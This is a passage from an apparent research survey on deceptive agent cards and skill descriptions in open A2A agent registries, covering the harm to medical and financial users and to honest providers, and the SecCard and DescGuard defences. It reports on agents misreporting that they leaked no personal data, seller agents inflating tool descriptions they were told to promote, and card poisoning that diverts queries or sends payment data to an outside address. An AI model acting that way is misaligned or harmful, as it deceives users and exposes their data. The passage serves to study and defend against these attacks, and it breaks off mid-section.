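| Harm | Medical query | Financial query | Is one diversion enough? |
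|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The attacker learns which medicines the user takes and can guess why | The attacker learns how much the user has and what they plan to do with it | Yes, as soon as the assistant sends the query |
| Wrong or self-serving answer | The agent calls the combination safe, although the user has kidney disease | The agent recommends a fund that pays its provider a commission | Yes, if the assistant relays the answer and the user acts on it |
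| Misuse of permissions | The agent copies the user's whole medical record | The agent moves money out of the account | Yes, if the assistant also grants access |
| Delay or denial of service | The agent keeps asking for details and never answers | The agent stalls until a transfer deadline has passed | Only if the matter is urgent |

The research literature appears to contain no case in which a deceptive skill description diverted a real user's query from an honest specialist. A case could have reached the press or a company's incident log without reaching researchers. Such a case would also be hard to recognise, because someone would have to know which agent would otherwise have received the query, and few users will see a router's scores.

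The nearest real examples come from skill marketplaces such as ClawHub. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) scanned 134,934 skills from three marketplaces, and its reviewers confirmed 131 as malicious. Of these, 82 hid their purpose behind a plausible function. One claimed to be a stock-analysis tool but sent every request through the attacker's server, where the attacker could read the user's portfolio identifiers and alter the replies. That is close to the financial scenario, but the study didn't count victims or check whether the listing had outranked an honest stock tool.

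*MalSkillBench* (2026) analysed 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and traced them to a few large campaigns, most of which adapted familiar ways of spreading malicious software. Attackers therefore publish harmful skills under false descriptions, but it is unknown whether any of them tune those descriptions to win queries from competitors.

### Disclosure comes first

An A2A agent receives the user's question as an ordinary message, so diverting a query to a deceptive agent discloses the question to that agent. In *Attractive Metadata Attack*, Mo and colleagues measured how much else an agent discloses when rewritten metadata leads it to call a malicious tool. They gave each agent an invented user profile with 11 personal details, including name, address and phone number, and told it not to disclose them. In targeted attacks, the leakage score, which compares the leaked text with the true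 details, ranged from 81% to 95% across the four models. The agents called the malicious tool in almost exactly the same share of cases, which implies that they nearly always supplied the private details when they called it.

Leakage scores for the user's query were 75% to 96%. The models were somewhat less likely to leak credit card numbers. These models are fairly old, and newer ones may follow a confidentiality instruction better.

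The malicious tools could request details by listing them as parameters. An A2A agent could instead ask for them through the protocol's request for more input. An assistant would have little reason to object if a medical agent asked which other medicines the user takes.

Personal data can also leak through a card without any diversion. *Agent Card Poisoning*, by Keysight, which sells security-testing tools, demonstrates this with a simulated hotel booking. The host agent gave its language model all the stored agent cards, one of which contained a malicious instruction. The model followed the instruction and sent the user's name, travel details and payment card data to an outside address, then delegated the booking as usual. Keysight reports one scenario and no success rate. A monitor would have a better chance of catching this attack than a diversion, because the data goes to an address outside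 the planned delegation, whereas a diverted query goes to the address on the chosen agent's card, as the protocol specifies.

Users can't count on their assistant to tell them about a leak. *AgentTell* (2026) tested web-browsing agents, which can reveal something about a user, such as their religion, just by opening a page. In 34.5% of the 4,663 sessions where information leaked, the agent claimed in its final message that it had disclosed no personal details.

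### From a bad agent to a bad answer

Li and colleagues come closest to testing what happens after an A2A system admits a dishonest agent. For *A2ASecBench*, they built small travel, healthcare and finance systems from the A2A project's sample code, each with a host that delegated to three remote agents. They included one agent whose card hid some of its functions, which the hosts never detected. The systems' scores on ordinary tasks fell from 0.872 to 0.595 in healthcare, from 0.962 to 0.749 in finance and from 0.853 to 0.682 in travel.

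The healthcare score fell by about a third, the largest drop of the three. The score measures how well the system did its tasks, so it doesn't show whether the failures would have endangered a patient. The dishonest agent was already part of the system, so it didn't have to beat an honest specialist for the work.

In the benchmark's impersonation test, with one genuine card among eleven, the models failed in about 82% of trials, only slightly better than the 91% expected from guessing. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

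Laws, Lazou and colleagues (2026), in *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*, measured harm after a malicious agent receives a task. Their network has no central router, so each agent does part of a task and then chooses another agent to continue it (hop-by-hop delegation). They gave teams of four agents puzzles that no agent had enough information to solve alone, and made one randomly chosen agent malicious. The table shows how often the team failed a task that it solved without an attack, counting only tasks that reached the malicious agent.

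| What the malicious agent did | GPT-6.1 Sol | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Returned a wrong answer to the user | 100% | 100% |
| Rewrote the user's task | 100% | 100% |
| Told another agent to return a wrong answer | 86% | 91% |
| Falsified an intermediate result | 46% | 86% |
| Altered the record of completed work | 43% | 56% |

The first row is true almost by definition. It describes what happens when a router sends a query to one agent and the assistant passes on the reply. The last two rows are more informative. When honest agents handled the task afterwards, GPT-6.1 Sol still got it wrong nearly half the time. The Qwen figures come from few runs, because that team solved only 38 of 100 without an attack. Tasks reached the malicious agents through normal delegation, so the study does not show how those agents might attract more work.

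These malicious agents also asked other agents for tasks stored in their memories. They recovered 94% of the relevant stored tasks from GPT-6.1 Sol and 55% from Qwen, as measured by overlap in wording. If the stored tasks were medical questions, the leak would affect even people whose queries had gone to the right agent.

A medical agent can also be misled by a colleague's suggestion. In *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions*, Liu, Mehta and colleagues (2026) simulated a clinic with GPT-4.1. A doctor agent questioned a patient agent, could consult a specialist agent, and then gave a diagnosis. A separate scripted agent suggested an area of medicine to consider when the doctor's diagnosis was least stable.

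Correct suggestions raised diagnostic accuracy from 50% to 56%, or to 60% when they came with reasons, while incorrect ones lowered it to 48%. These figures appear to come from 50 cases, so the drop would be a single case. In a subset of 25 cases, incorrect suggestions during the patient interview cut accuracy from 60% to 32%, a difference of seven cases. These samples are too small to estimate the effect precisely. The suggestions also stood in for human input and were only hints, whereas a malicious specialist agent could argue for a wrong diagnosis over several turns.

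### Whether the assistant acts on the answer

An assistant that also hears from other agents could reject a bad answer. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* tested this with 1,890 computer tasks, such as freeing disk space or installing a skill. An orchestrator, the model in charge, could delegate to four subagents, one of which had a goal that put the user's system at risk. Even when another subagent's evidence contradicted the risky advice, the orchestrator acted on that advice in 72.0% of cases on average, with rates from 48.0% to 100% across the 16 systems.

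The orchestrator also received labels describing each subagent, such as whether its underlying model came from the same family as the orchestrator's own. With those labels reversed, the orchestrator obtained the risky response in 74.6% of tasks, up from 25.9%. The system acted on the risky subagent's advice in 25.3% of tasks, up from 18.1%.

In a follow-up test with one model, proving that the labels were genuine increased the harm under all three software frameworks tested, though negligibly in one. The study covers only actions on a computer, and a language model scored the runs, so the percentages shouldn't be read as rates for medical or financial advice.

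### Permissions

A remote A2A agent runs on its provider's servers and can't reach the user's accounts unless the assistant supplies access, for example by sending a login token. How bad this harm can get therefore depends on what the assistant shares. A user who wants advice about a fund needs to share a balance at most. If the assistant shares only that, the attacker doesn't get the access needed to move money.

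Skills are riskier because they run inside the user's own agent. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a "consent gap", in which the user's approval of a skill covers everything the agent can do, not just what the skill's description mentions. A skill that claims to analyse shares might be able to use the agent's access to email or files. Of the 82 disguised skills found on marketplaces, 35 aimed to steal credentials, the most common goal.

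Misused permissions also leave little chance for correction. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, the system recovered in only 3.9% of cases after a dangerous action had gone through.

### Delay

Laws and colleagues also had malicious agents waste time, for instance by passing each task to the least capable colleague or demanding that all work go back through them. At worst, a task on GPT-6.1 Sol took about two minutes, 2.7 times the usual 45 seconds. On the slower Qwen model, it took more than ten minutes, 3.2 times as long as usual. One attack padded the task with extra text, so GPT-6.1 Sol had to read 7.7 times as much, which mainly raises costs for whoever pays for the model. The attacks also reduced accuracy on GPT-6.1 Sol from 91% to between 74% and 84%.

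A ten-minute wait would seldom hurt someone choosing a pension fund, but it could hurt someone with chest pain who is waiting for an answer before calling an ambulance. An assistant can limit the harm by setting a deadline and then asking the next agent on the list, unless the same attacker runs that agent too.

### Why medicine and finance are costly domains to lose

Medical and financial questions contain information that is hard to make private again. A user can change a leaked password but not a diagnosis, and a fraudster can use the news of a recent inheritance long after the user asked about it.

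Users often can't tell that an answer is bad. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people invented chatbot conversations and asked whether the advice was accurate. For heartburn, 77% recognised the inaccurate advice, but for chest pain only 42% did. People didn't always do worse on dangerous topics, since 71% spotted bad advice about a child's high fever. Disclaimers and a tentative tone made little consistent difference. Denecke and Gabarron labelled the answers themselves, without a clinician, and used only one inaccurate answer per complaint.

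In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025), 300 participants rated low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as answers from doctors. The models that wrote those answers are now several years old, but a malicious provider can deliberately give inaccurate answers with a very good model. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, a survey experiment, found that people relied more on whether the advice seemed intuitive than on whether it came from a nurse or an AI. An attacker could therefore make a false answer more believable by matching it to what people already expect. Showing users which agent had answered would probably help only a little.

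These studies all concern health. Financial advice may be even harder to check, since a good investment can lose money or a bad one make it, so the outcome of one decision is weak evidence of the advice's quality. People might also never learn of an undisclosed commission.

The harm also tends to appear late. If a weather agent is wrong, its users know the next day. A poor choice of pension fund might take a decade to show, and a harmful combination of medicines can damage the kidneys for months without obvious symptoms. By then the user may not connect the harm with the answer, and the assistant may have sent the same agent many more queries. User complaints are therefore a poor way to find malicious agents in these domains.

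### When several answers protect the user

Suppose an assistant asks three agents and takes a majority vote, and each honest agent is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. If all three are honest, the majority is right 97% of the time. If one is malicious and always wrong, both honest agents need to be right, which happens 81% of the time. This is far better than relying on the malicious agent alone, but worse than asking one honest specialist. If an attacker gets two agents onto the shortlist, the honest one can never win the vote.

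Real assistants use a language model to weigh answers, and it doesn't always choose the majority answer. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, consulting all four subagents cut the adoption of unsafe advice from 63.8% to 33.5%. But among tasks where one response recommended a dangerous action, 84.0% also had a safer response, and the safer response decided the outcome in only 25.0%.

Risk spread further in 13.4% of tasks when the orchestrator changed its mind before its first action, and in 56.5% when it did so afterwards. The orchestrator kept preferring the risky response in 3.3% of cases when the contradicting evidence came from a different model family, and in 24.0% when it came from the same family. An assistant that consults several agents should therefore choose ones built on different models and wait for all their answers before it acts.

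Comparing answers gives little protection if every agent works from the same corrupted material. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, added a misleading passage to medical cases and compared single models with teams of agents that discussed each case. On one benchmark, the passage changed the answer to the attacker's choice in 28.7% of cases for a single Qwen model, 26.8% for one team design and 21.7% for another. With Llama, the rates were 52.2% for a single model and 60.9% for the first team design.

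A diversion could have the same effect if the malicious agent goes first and the others build on its summary of the case. If the assistant instead sends each agent the original question separately, the honest agents don't see that summary and can disagree. Checking a claim on its own also seems to work better than discussing it. Sakib and colleagues asked a model that had followed the misleading passage to compare the passage with the patient's symptoms and test results, and the model rejected it in 84% to 89% of cases.

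Consulting more agents protects the answer from a single malicious agent but exposes the user's query to more providers. If an assistant asks the three top-ranked agents, that agent only needs to rank third to receive the query.

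## Harm to honest providers and to the market they sell in

Deceptive agents take business from honest specialists. He and colleagues measured a 68% first-place rate for such agents under two of their five rankers. At that rate, if a router uses only the top-ranked agent and handles 1,000 queries a month in one domain, 680 would go to the attacker and 320 to everyone else. Four specialists who had shared the 1,000 equally would each drop from 250 queries to 80. A specialist that pays $100 a month for a drug database would then spend $1.25 on it per query instead of $0.40.

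This is only an illustration. The pool in that experiment contained few specialists, so some of the 680 queries might never have reached one.

If the router delegates to the top three agents, most specialists still get their queries, but the attacker also contributes to the answers. The effect on a specialist's income then depends on the payment terms. An agent that charges per call loses nothing at first, while one that earns money only when the assistant uses its answer competes with a dishonest agent on every query. The specialist may also get part of the blame for a bad combined answer.

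An attacker with many agents can take the remaining places on the shortlist too. In *ToolFlood*, Jawad and Brunel (2026) added fake tools to a large catalogue until they made up about 1% of it. For up to 95% of the target queries, every tool on the shortlist was the attacker's. The attack assumes that one party can publish many entries, sometimes hundreds. Jawad and Brunel consider this realistic for open registries, where a publisher needs only a free account or a cheap domain.

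A provider may never learn why its traffic fell. An A2A agent receives only the tasks that clients send it, with no record of the queries that a router sent to another agent instead. The drop could be due to a deceptive rival, a better honest one, a new embedding model or less demand. The provider could search the registry with its own test questions to see which agents outrank it, but it can't do this with a router that runs privately inside someone else's assistant.

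Developers of ChatGPT apps discuss low usage in *When Do Our Apps Surface To Users?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. One estimated that about 5 million people a week asked questions closely matching their tool's description, yet the app had around 50 users a day. In another post, a developer reported a fall to one or two users a day. The thread contains no evidence of a deceptive competitor, but the developers could not tell from these numbers alone whether one was diverting their queries.

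### False claims about a rival

A provider can also lose business when a competitor's description contains a false claim about it. *Standing, Not Truth* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) tests this attack on software packages, with claims such as that a rival package is no longer maintained. The attacker is a lawful publisher with a genuine account and writes only in its own registry entry. It can read competitors' entries but can't change them, the agent, the order of results or structured fields such as release dates.

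The attack works only if the claim reaches the text the agent reasons over and bears on the criterion the agent uses to decide. In a large agent registry, the first condition means that the attacker's own card must make the shortlist, since a false remark about a rival doesn't lower the rival's relevance score.

The researchers built pairs of competing packages and asked models to choose one. In some tests the model only named its choice, and in others it had to call an installation tool.

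| Model | What the model did | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Named a package | 90 of 90 |
| gpt-oss 120B | Named a package | 66 of 90 |
| gpt-oss 120B | Called the installation tool | 58 of 72 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Called the installation tool | 43 of 72 |
| GPT-5.5 | Called the installation tool | 0 of 72 |
| 13 further models, combined | Named a package | 426 of 840 |

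Without the false claim, the first two models chose correctly in all 180 control cases. In one pair, the honest package had a release 14 months newer and 69 times as many weekly downloads, but the agent still installed the attacker's. A valid signature on the attacker's package barely changed the result, with 69 of 72 attacks succeeding. In half the replies, the model cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim.

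The second condition explains much of the variation between tasks. When a shopping agent had to choose by a displayed star rating, false claims changed at most 4 of 59 choices. In shopping scenarios from an earlier study by the same researchers, false claims that a rival product had been discontinued changed 39 of 75 choices. Those listings had no field showing whether a product was still on sale, so the agent couldn't check the claim. A2A agent cards are more like those listings, because they have no ratings, download counts or release dates. Visible evidence doesn't always prevent diversion, though. With packages, 45 of 72 attacks succeeded even when the task told the agent to decide by the release-date and deprecation fields.

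Louck and colleagues base their standing rule on who published each entry, which a registry already records, because it can't easily find out whether a competitor has really abandoned its product. A claim is admissible when

s = u or s ∈ A(p)

Here s is the publisher, u is the party the claim is about, p is the kind of claim, and A(p) is the set of parties the registry authorises to make claims of that kind. A medical agent could say that it checks drug interactions, but not that a competitor's drug database is out of date. A drug regulator could make the claim about the competitor if the registry had authorised it to make claims of that kind.

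In a test of this rule, a language model flagged all 72 attack entries and only 6 of 645 pairs of real listings. Deleting the flagged sentence stopped 130 of 131 successful attacks and changed none of 348 choices between honest packages. Among the 13 further models, 44 of 426 successful attacks survived the deletion. Some of those models may have preferred the attacker's package anyway, since 28 choices survived even when the researchers deleted the whole description.

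The rule would also delete true warnings. If one provider discovered that another was leaking medical records, it could not report this in its own entry without the registry's authorisation. Someone would have to decide who gets that authority and settle disputes about it. The researchers wrote the false claims in their own tests, so the results don't show how often real publishers lie about competitors. In 353 pairs of real packages, they found three genuine claims about a competitor, and none affected the agent's choice.

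### A market for lemons

The standing rule lets each provider praise itself. Mittal uses George Akerlof's 1970 "market for lemons" model to analyse what happens when nobody can check such praise. In the model, buyers who can't tell good used cars from bad ones ("lemons") pay an average price, so owners of good cars have little reason to sell.

In Mittal's model, reliable providers complete a task correctly with probability 0.92 and unreliable ones with probability 0.55. Each provider knows which kind it is and can make any claim at no cost. Callers see only the claim. A provider earns more, through either more work or higher fees, when callers expect it to be more reliable.

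Theorem 1 states that no claim can separate the two kinds. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose callers expected more from agents described as "clinically validated" than from agents described in plainer terms. A provider using the plainer description could then switch at no cost and earn more. An equilibrium is a state in which no provider gains by changing its claim, so this can't be one. The same argument applies to any two claims that lead callers to different expectations. Every provider therefore gets the same expected reliability, which is the average

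ρ = λ · 0.92 + (1 − λ) · 0.55

where λ is the share of reliable providers. If that share is half, ρ is 0.735. Suppose a provider earns $1,000 a month multiplied by its expected reliability. Reliable and unreliable providers each earn $735, whereas they would earn $920 and $550 if callers could tell them apart.

In Corollary 1.1, providers also choose whether to become reliable. Suppose this costs $100 a month, for better data and more testing. One provider among many barely changes the average, so it earns $735 whether or not it invests, but keeps only $635 if it does. So no provider invests, the share of reliable providers falls to zero, and each earns $550. If all of them had invested and callers had known it, each would have kept $820.

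Reliable providers may also leave. If a provider can earn $800 a month elsewhere, it has no reason to stay for $735, and its departure lowers the average for the rest. If providers have many levels of quality instead of two, each departure can cause the next.

Mittal also ran a simulation in which half the providers invested at the start. Within a few rounds, almost none were investing and reliability had fallen to 0.55. At that level, a chain of five agents that each depend on the last is right about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

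The simulation uses assumed reliabilities and contains no language models or real agents. It shows that the equations behave as the proofs predict, not that any registry is decaying. Mittal treats overclaiming as an honest mistake, but in the proof a provider knows its own quality and chooses the claim that pays best, so the theorem fits knowing exaggeration better than honest error. Neither case covers an attacker who wants users' data. Such an attacker would probably stay in the market after low pay had driven honest providers out.

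It is also doubtful that callers behave like textbook buyers. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulates markets for expert services, with GPT-5.1 agents as buyers and sellers. As in medicine or car repair, the expert knows better than the customer what the customer needs. More customers took part than in experiments with people, but business was far more concentrated among a few sellers. The effects of making the service verifiable or adding reputation were much less clear than with people. So agent markets may not collapse as Akerlof's model predicts, but an honest provider could still lose its customers to a few dominant sellers.

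### Where claims are not free

The proof assumes that a provider loses nothing by making a false claim and that callers judge the claim without considering who makes it. Both assumptions are nearly true for an unknown provider in an open registry, where publishing is almost free and usually nobody reviews the text first.

Closed catalogues make false claims riskier. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines*, which apply to everything in the ChatGPT directory, require developers to verify their identity and write descriptions that match what a tool does. They ban unverifiable claims, comparisons with other products and attempts to influence which plugin the model picks. OpenAI may remove developers for misrepresentation. The ban on comparisons is stricter than the standing rule because it has no exception for authorised parties. The guidelines don't show how many false claims reviewers catch, though. Yu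 and colleagues point out that Google Cloud and AWS review agents before listing them in their marketplaces, but have no criterion that excludes broad claims of coverage or reliability.

Strict rules can also keep honest specialists out. OpenAI forbids plugins from processing protected health information, which would rule out many medical agents that need a patient's records to give good answers.

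The second assumption fails for well-known brands, because callers can trust a hospital's signed card more than the same words from a stranger. Models may already treat providers differently, though not necessarily for good reasons. *BiasBusters* (2025) found that models favour some providers over others that offer equivalent tools, and that repeated exposure to one provider's service during training strengthens the preference. This gives well-known providers an advantage over new specialists with better answers.

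Contracts solve the problem for providers that have them. If a clinic signs a contract with a drug-interaction service after a trial and configures its assistant to call that service, no router has to choose between skill descriptions. But each contract takes time to negotiate, so contracts help least with the one-off queries from strangers that open networks exist to serve.

Open reputation systems could do more, but so far they contain little. ERC-8004 is a standard for registering agents and recording feedback on blockchains. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found that only 3% of registered agents on Ethereum, 4% on BSC and 15% on Base had a valid registration file and a declared service. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), a review of the field, reports many registrations but little actual use.

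The lemons model fits some parts of the market much better than others. A small medical agent listed in an open registry, with no famous name or contracts, closely resembles the provider in the proof. Mittal shows that testing can restore honest claims if faking competence costs more than it earns.

### Why honest providers embellish too

An honest provider that loses queries to exaggeration can exaggerate too, and the experiments suggest that this works better than accuracy alone. Wang compared a checkable specification, such as a forecast's resolution in kilometres, with a single superlative. For both small OpenAI models, the increases in a tool's selection rate from the two were within 3 percentage points of each other. Combining four kinds of praise raised the rate as much as the specification did, or more. A provider that pays to measure its accuracy and publishes the figure may gain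 no more than one that calls itself world-class.

*Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024) showed that manipulating LLMs to favor one's own product leads to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each seller does better by manipulating but all do worse when everyone does it.

| | Agent B describes itself plainly | Agent B manipulates |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent A describes itself plainly** | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 30, B gets 70 |
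| **Agent A manipulates** | A gets 70, B gets 30 | A gets 45, B gets 45 |

A and B each get more queries by manipulating, whatever the other does. When both manipulate, the assistant rejects both for ten of the queries. The study found this pattern with search results and plugins. When several plugins attacked at once, a Claude model went back to recommending only a neutral source or none. The study's attacks worked largely by manipulating the model directly, so they are cruder than an honest provider's embellishment.

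*Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (2025) models the contest as a repeated game that accounts for the cost of attacking and the value of future income. It recommends raising the cost of manipulation and rewarding long-term good behaviour through reputation. An unknown provider has little reputation to lose, so reputation rewards would restrain established providers more than new ones.

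The best evidence of an arms race comes from *Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), which studied a market of real tools, ten for Amazon data and ten for Instagram data. The researchers first ran every tool to record which of its platform's 360 questions it could answer. Each tool had a seller agent that could rewrite its description before each of 19 rounds. The seller could see what its own tool returned and how often buyers had chosen each tool. Its only instruction was to get its tool selected more often. The buyers, Claude Code and Codex, saw only the descriptions.

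Sellers run by each of the five models added claims, including some about data their tools mostly failed to return. Tang and colleagues call this toolflation. The table gives the share of choices that went to the most capable tool, averaged over the two buyers.

| Model writing the descriptions | Amazon | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| None (vendors' original text) | 63% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 75% |
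| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49% | 65% |
| Grok 4.6 | 47% | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11% | 16% |

Under the first four models, buyers still got answers about as often as before, because the lost choices went to other capable tools. The best provider could therefore lose most of its customers without any user noticing a problem. The averages also hide large differences between buyers. With GPT-5.6 Sol writing the Amazon descriptions, the most capable tool got 90% of Claude Code's choices and 8% of Codex's.

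The market with Gemini sellers came close to the one in Mittal's theorem. The sellers copied the most popular descriptions until the tools sounded alike, and buyers then picked the first tool on the list for 61% to 79% of questions. The buyers' success rate fell from almost 90% to about 30% on Amazon, where choosing at random would succeed 28% of the time, and from 77% to 40% on Instagram. Tools that could answer fewer than a tenth of the questions, and that no buyer had chosen at first, received 12% to 27% of all choices.

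Sellers in all of these markets could make claims for free, but only the Gemini sellers made the descriptions useless. Tang and colleagues attribute the difference to the restraint of the other language models, a factor that the lemons model doesn't include. The runs were short, and no seller could improve its tool or leave, so the experiment doesn't test whether investment in tools collapses.

In a shorter rerun on Amazon, the Gemini sellers exaggerated only mildly when one added sentence told them to claim only what their tools returned. The exaggeration got worse when they were told that their revenue depended entirely on being selected. Vendors write these instructions, and a vendor losing customers to exaggerated descriptions has a financial reason to leave out the honesty sentence.

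## Checking descriptions before a router reads them

A registry can't make vendors ask their writing models for honest descriptions, but it can check each description before a router reads it. Two defences published in late 2026 work this way. SecCard, by Guirao Aguilera and colleagues, looks for signs of manipulation in an agent card and returns a verdict. DescGuard, by Yu and colleagues, rewrites the description to keep only certain kinds of information, without judging the provider. Both need only the text, so they also work for remote agents whose code the registry can't inspect.

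### How SecCard examines a card

SecCard (Secure Card Analysis for Risk Detection) first validates the card's structure, rejecting any file that is malformed or lacks one of the eight required fields. This removes error pages and unrelated files, but a deceptive provider can fill in the fields as easily as an honest one.

A program then applies fixed language rules. It replaces look-alike characters with ordinary Latin letters and searches the text for seven kinds of warning sign:

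- commands, or phrases that imitate system messages
- superlatives, unsupported performance figures and comparisons with rivals
- references to sensitive actions, such as reading passwords or transferring money
- suspicious network addresses
- invisible characters and others that can disguise text
- unusually long descriptions
- skills that share little vocabulary with the agent's general description

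Each sign adds points to a severity score. A card with 8 or more points counts as malicious, one with 3 to 7 as suspicious, and one with fewer than 3 as benign. No language model reads the card at this stage, so an embedded instruction can't sway the result.

Because the rules can't interpret meaning, SecCard also gives the card to an LLM judge, which chooses among the same three verdicts. The judge reads the fields that could influence a router, such as the name, description, provider and skills. It runs as a separate copy of a model, with no tools, memory or earlier conversation. A deceptive card can therefore cause a wrong verdict, but it can't use the judge to call an agent or alter the router. The isolation also prevents the judge from looking up the provider or trying out the agent.

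SecCard doesn't merge the rules' score and the judge's verdict into one decision. An operator might admit benign cards automatically and send the rest to a human reviewer. All the detection rates in the paper are for the judge alone, so it's unclear how much the rules add.

### What the judges caught

Only 28 of the 310 real cards in the survey were suspicious or malicious, too few to test ten types of attack, so Guirao Aguilera and colleagues built two larger test sets. For the first, they picked 60 benign real cards at random and made ten altered versions of each, one per type of attack, keeping the originals as controls. For the second, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 260 synthetic attack cards for settings including healthcare, law and finance, with manipulation that ranged from overt to subtle.

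Recall is the share of attack cards that the judge catches. For cards the researchers labelled malicious, the judge had to give the same label, but for those they labelled suspicious, either "suspicious" or "malicious" counted. GPT-5.5 did best on the altered real cards, with 97.0% recall and false alarms on 1.7% of the controls. On the synthetic cards, recall for the nine judges ranged from 25.8% to 92.3%, although all had the same prompt.

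The table gives each judge's recall on skill deception and ranking manipulation, the two types closest to Skill Description Deception.

| Judge | Skill deception, altered real cards | Skill deception, synthetic cards | Ranking manipulation, altered real cards | Ranking manipulation, synthetic cards | All ten types, synthetic cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 89% | 100% | 86% | 92.3% |
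| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 88% | 86% | 82% | 69% | 86.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 77% | 65% | 60% | 81.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85% | 69% | 75% | 57% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 95% | 89% | 52% | 31% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 83% | 71% | 60% | 57% | 70.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 57% | 62% | 66% | 63.5% |
| Phi-4 14B | 35% | 40% | 17% | 17% | 42.7% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 13% | 23% | 23% | 17% | 25.8% |

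GPT-5.4-mini matched GPT-5.5 on synthetic skill deception but detected only 31% of the ranking manipulation. So an operator who switches to a faster judge can't assume it will miss the same cards as the old one.

The 98% for skill deception shows that GPT-5.5 can spot text that looks deceptive, but not how often it would spot a modest, plausible claim that is false. The label on an attack card records the kind of manipulation the researchers intended, and nobody ran an agent to see whether it had the advertised skill. The judge had only the text, so it must have found its clues there, perhaps an extravagant promise or a skill that didn't fit the rest of the card.

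### How many honest cards the judge flags

On the 310 real cards, GPT-5.5 flagged 25 of the 28 that the human annotators had labelled suspicious or malicious, a recall of 89.3%. It also flagged 14 benign cards, so 25 of its 39 flags were correct, a precision of 64.1%. The table compares all nine judges on the real cards and on the 60 controls.

| Judge | Recall on the 28 untrusted cards | Precision | False alarms on all 282 benign cards | False alarms on the 60 controls |
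|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 82.1% | 92.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3% | 64.1% | 5.0% | 1.7% |
| Mistral Nemo | 96.4% | 39.1% | 14.9% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 85.7% | 33.3% | 17.0% | 15.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 27.0% | 25.9% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% | 25.9% | 28.4% | 6.7% |
| Llama 3.1 | 96.4% | 17.9% | 44.0% | 26.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100.0% | 17.8% | 45.7% | 15.0% |
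| Phi-4 | 100.0% | 17.6% | 46.5% | 26.7% |

GPT-5.5's 1.7% on the controls is one false alarm in 60 cards, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 9%. The controls also seem to have been easier than the other benign cards, since every judge raised fewer false alarms on them. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 9 of the 60, but at its rate on all 282 benign cards, it would have flagged about 27. A gap that large is very unlikely in a random sample, and the paper doesn't explain it. The rates on all 282 cards are a better guide to what a registry should expect.

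Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when deceptive cards are rare. If a share π of the cards is deceptive, and the judge has recall r and false-alarm rate f, then

precision = π · r / [ π · r + (1 − π) · f ]

In a registry of 10,000 cards, 1% of them deceptive, a judge with 97% recall and a 1.7% false alarm rate would flag 97 of the 100 deceptive cards and about 168 of the 9,900 honest ones, so only 37% of the flagged cards would be deceptive. At GPT-5.5's rates on the real cards, the judge would flag 89 deceptive and 495 honest cards, and precision would fall to 15%. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite would do better here, flagging 82 deceptive cards and about 70 honest ones.

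At ten minutes per card, a person needs 44 hours to review the 265 flagged cards in the first case and 97 hours to review the 584 in the second. A registry that rejects flagged cards automatically saves this work, but in the second case it shuts out one honest provider in 20. Human review helps only if the reviewer can learn something the judge couldn't, for example by contacting the provider or trying the agent.

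### DescGuard keeps only the interface

DescGuard keeps only the four kinds of information in a description that Yu and colleagues think a planner needs: the agent's function, inputs, outputs and limits on use. It doesn't try to detect malicious descriptions.

A simple program first removes invisible characters and web markup. A language model then processes the text in three steps:

1. It tones down emphasis, such as capital letters, exclamation marks and emphatic words.
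2. It extracts whatever fits the four categories and describes this agent. It discards advice about how to plan, and remarks about how other agents should behave.
3. It restates the remainder as plain facts about the agent and deletes unbounded claims.

For example, DescGuard turns a request to send the agent a file path into a statement that its input is a file path. It removes advice to split every task into tiny steps and a claim to handle any medical question. It doesn't add missing information, so if the provider never stated any limits, the cleaned description has none either.

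A separate language model checks the output of each step. If it finds a fault, it returns the reason and the step runs again, up to a set number of attempts. A description that never passes doesn't reach the planner.

Yu and colleagues tested DescGuard against three of their eight attacks. The planner solved 84.31% of tasks with no attack or defence.

| Attack | What it distorts | No attack | Attack | Attack with DescGuard | Tasks solved under attack | Tasks solved with DescGuard |
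|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-fragmentation | Subtasks per task | 2.00 | 6.30 | 2.19 | 68.63% | 86.27% |
| Agent exclusion | Plans that use the web-search worker | 60.38% | 3.77% | 56.60% | 37.25% | 84.31% |
| Overworking | Subtasks that demand excessive effort | 39.62% | 54.40% | 47.75% | 66.67% | 82.35% |

DescGuard brought the success rate back to roughly its normal level in all three cases, although the planner still requested somewhat too much effort after the overworking attack. The recovery from agent exclusion is the most convincing result because that attack had done so much damage. Yu and colleagues repeated the tests with worker descriptions from public marketplaces, and the plans again returned close to normal. They don't report task success for those runs.

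The three tests leave out over-assignment, the attack closest to Skill Description Deception. DescGuard should weaken over-assignment by deleting claims of broad coverage, but this has not been measured.

### What cleaning costs honest providers

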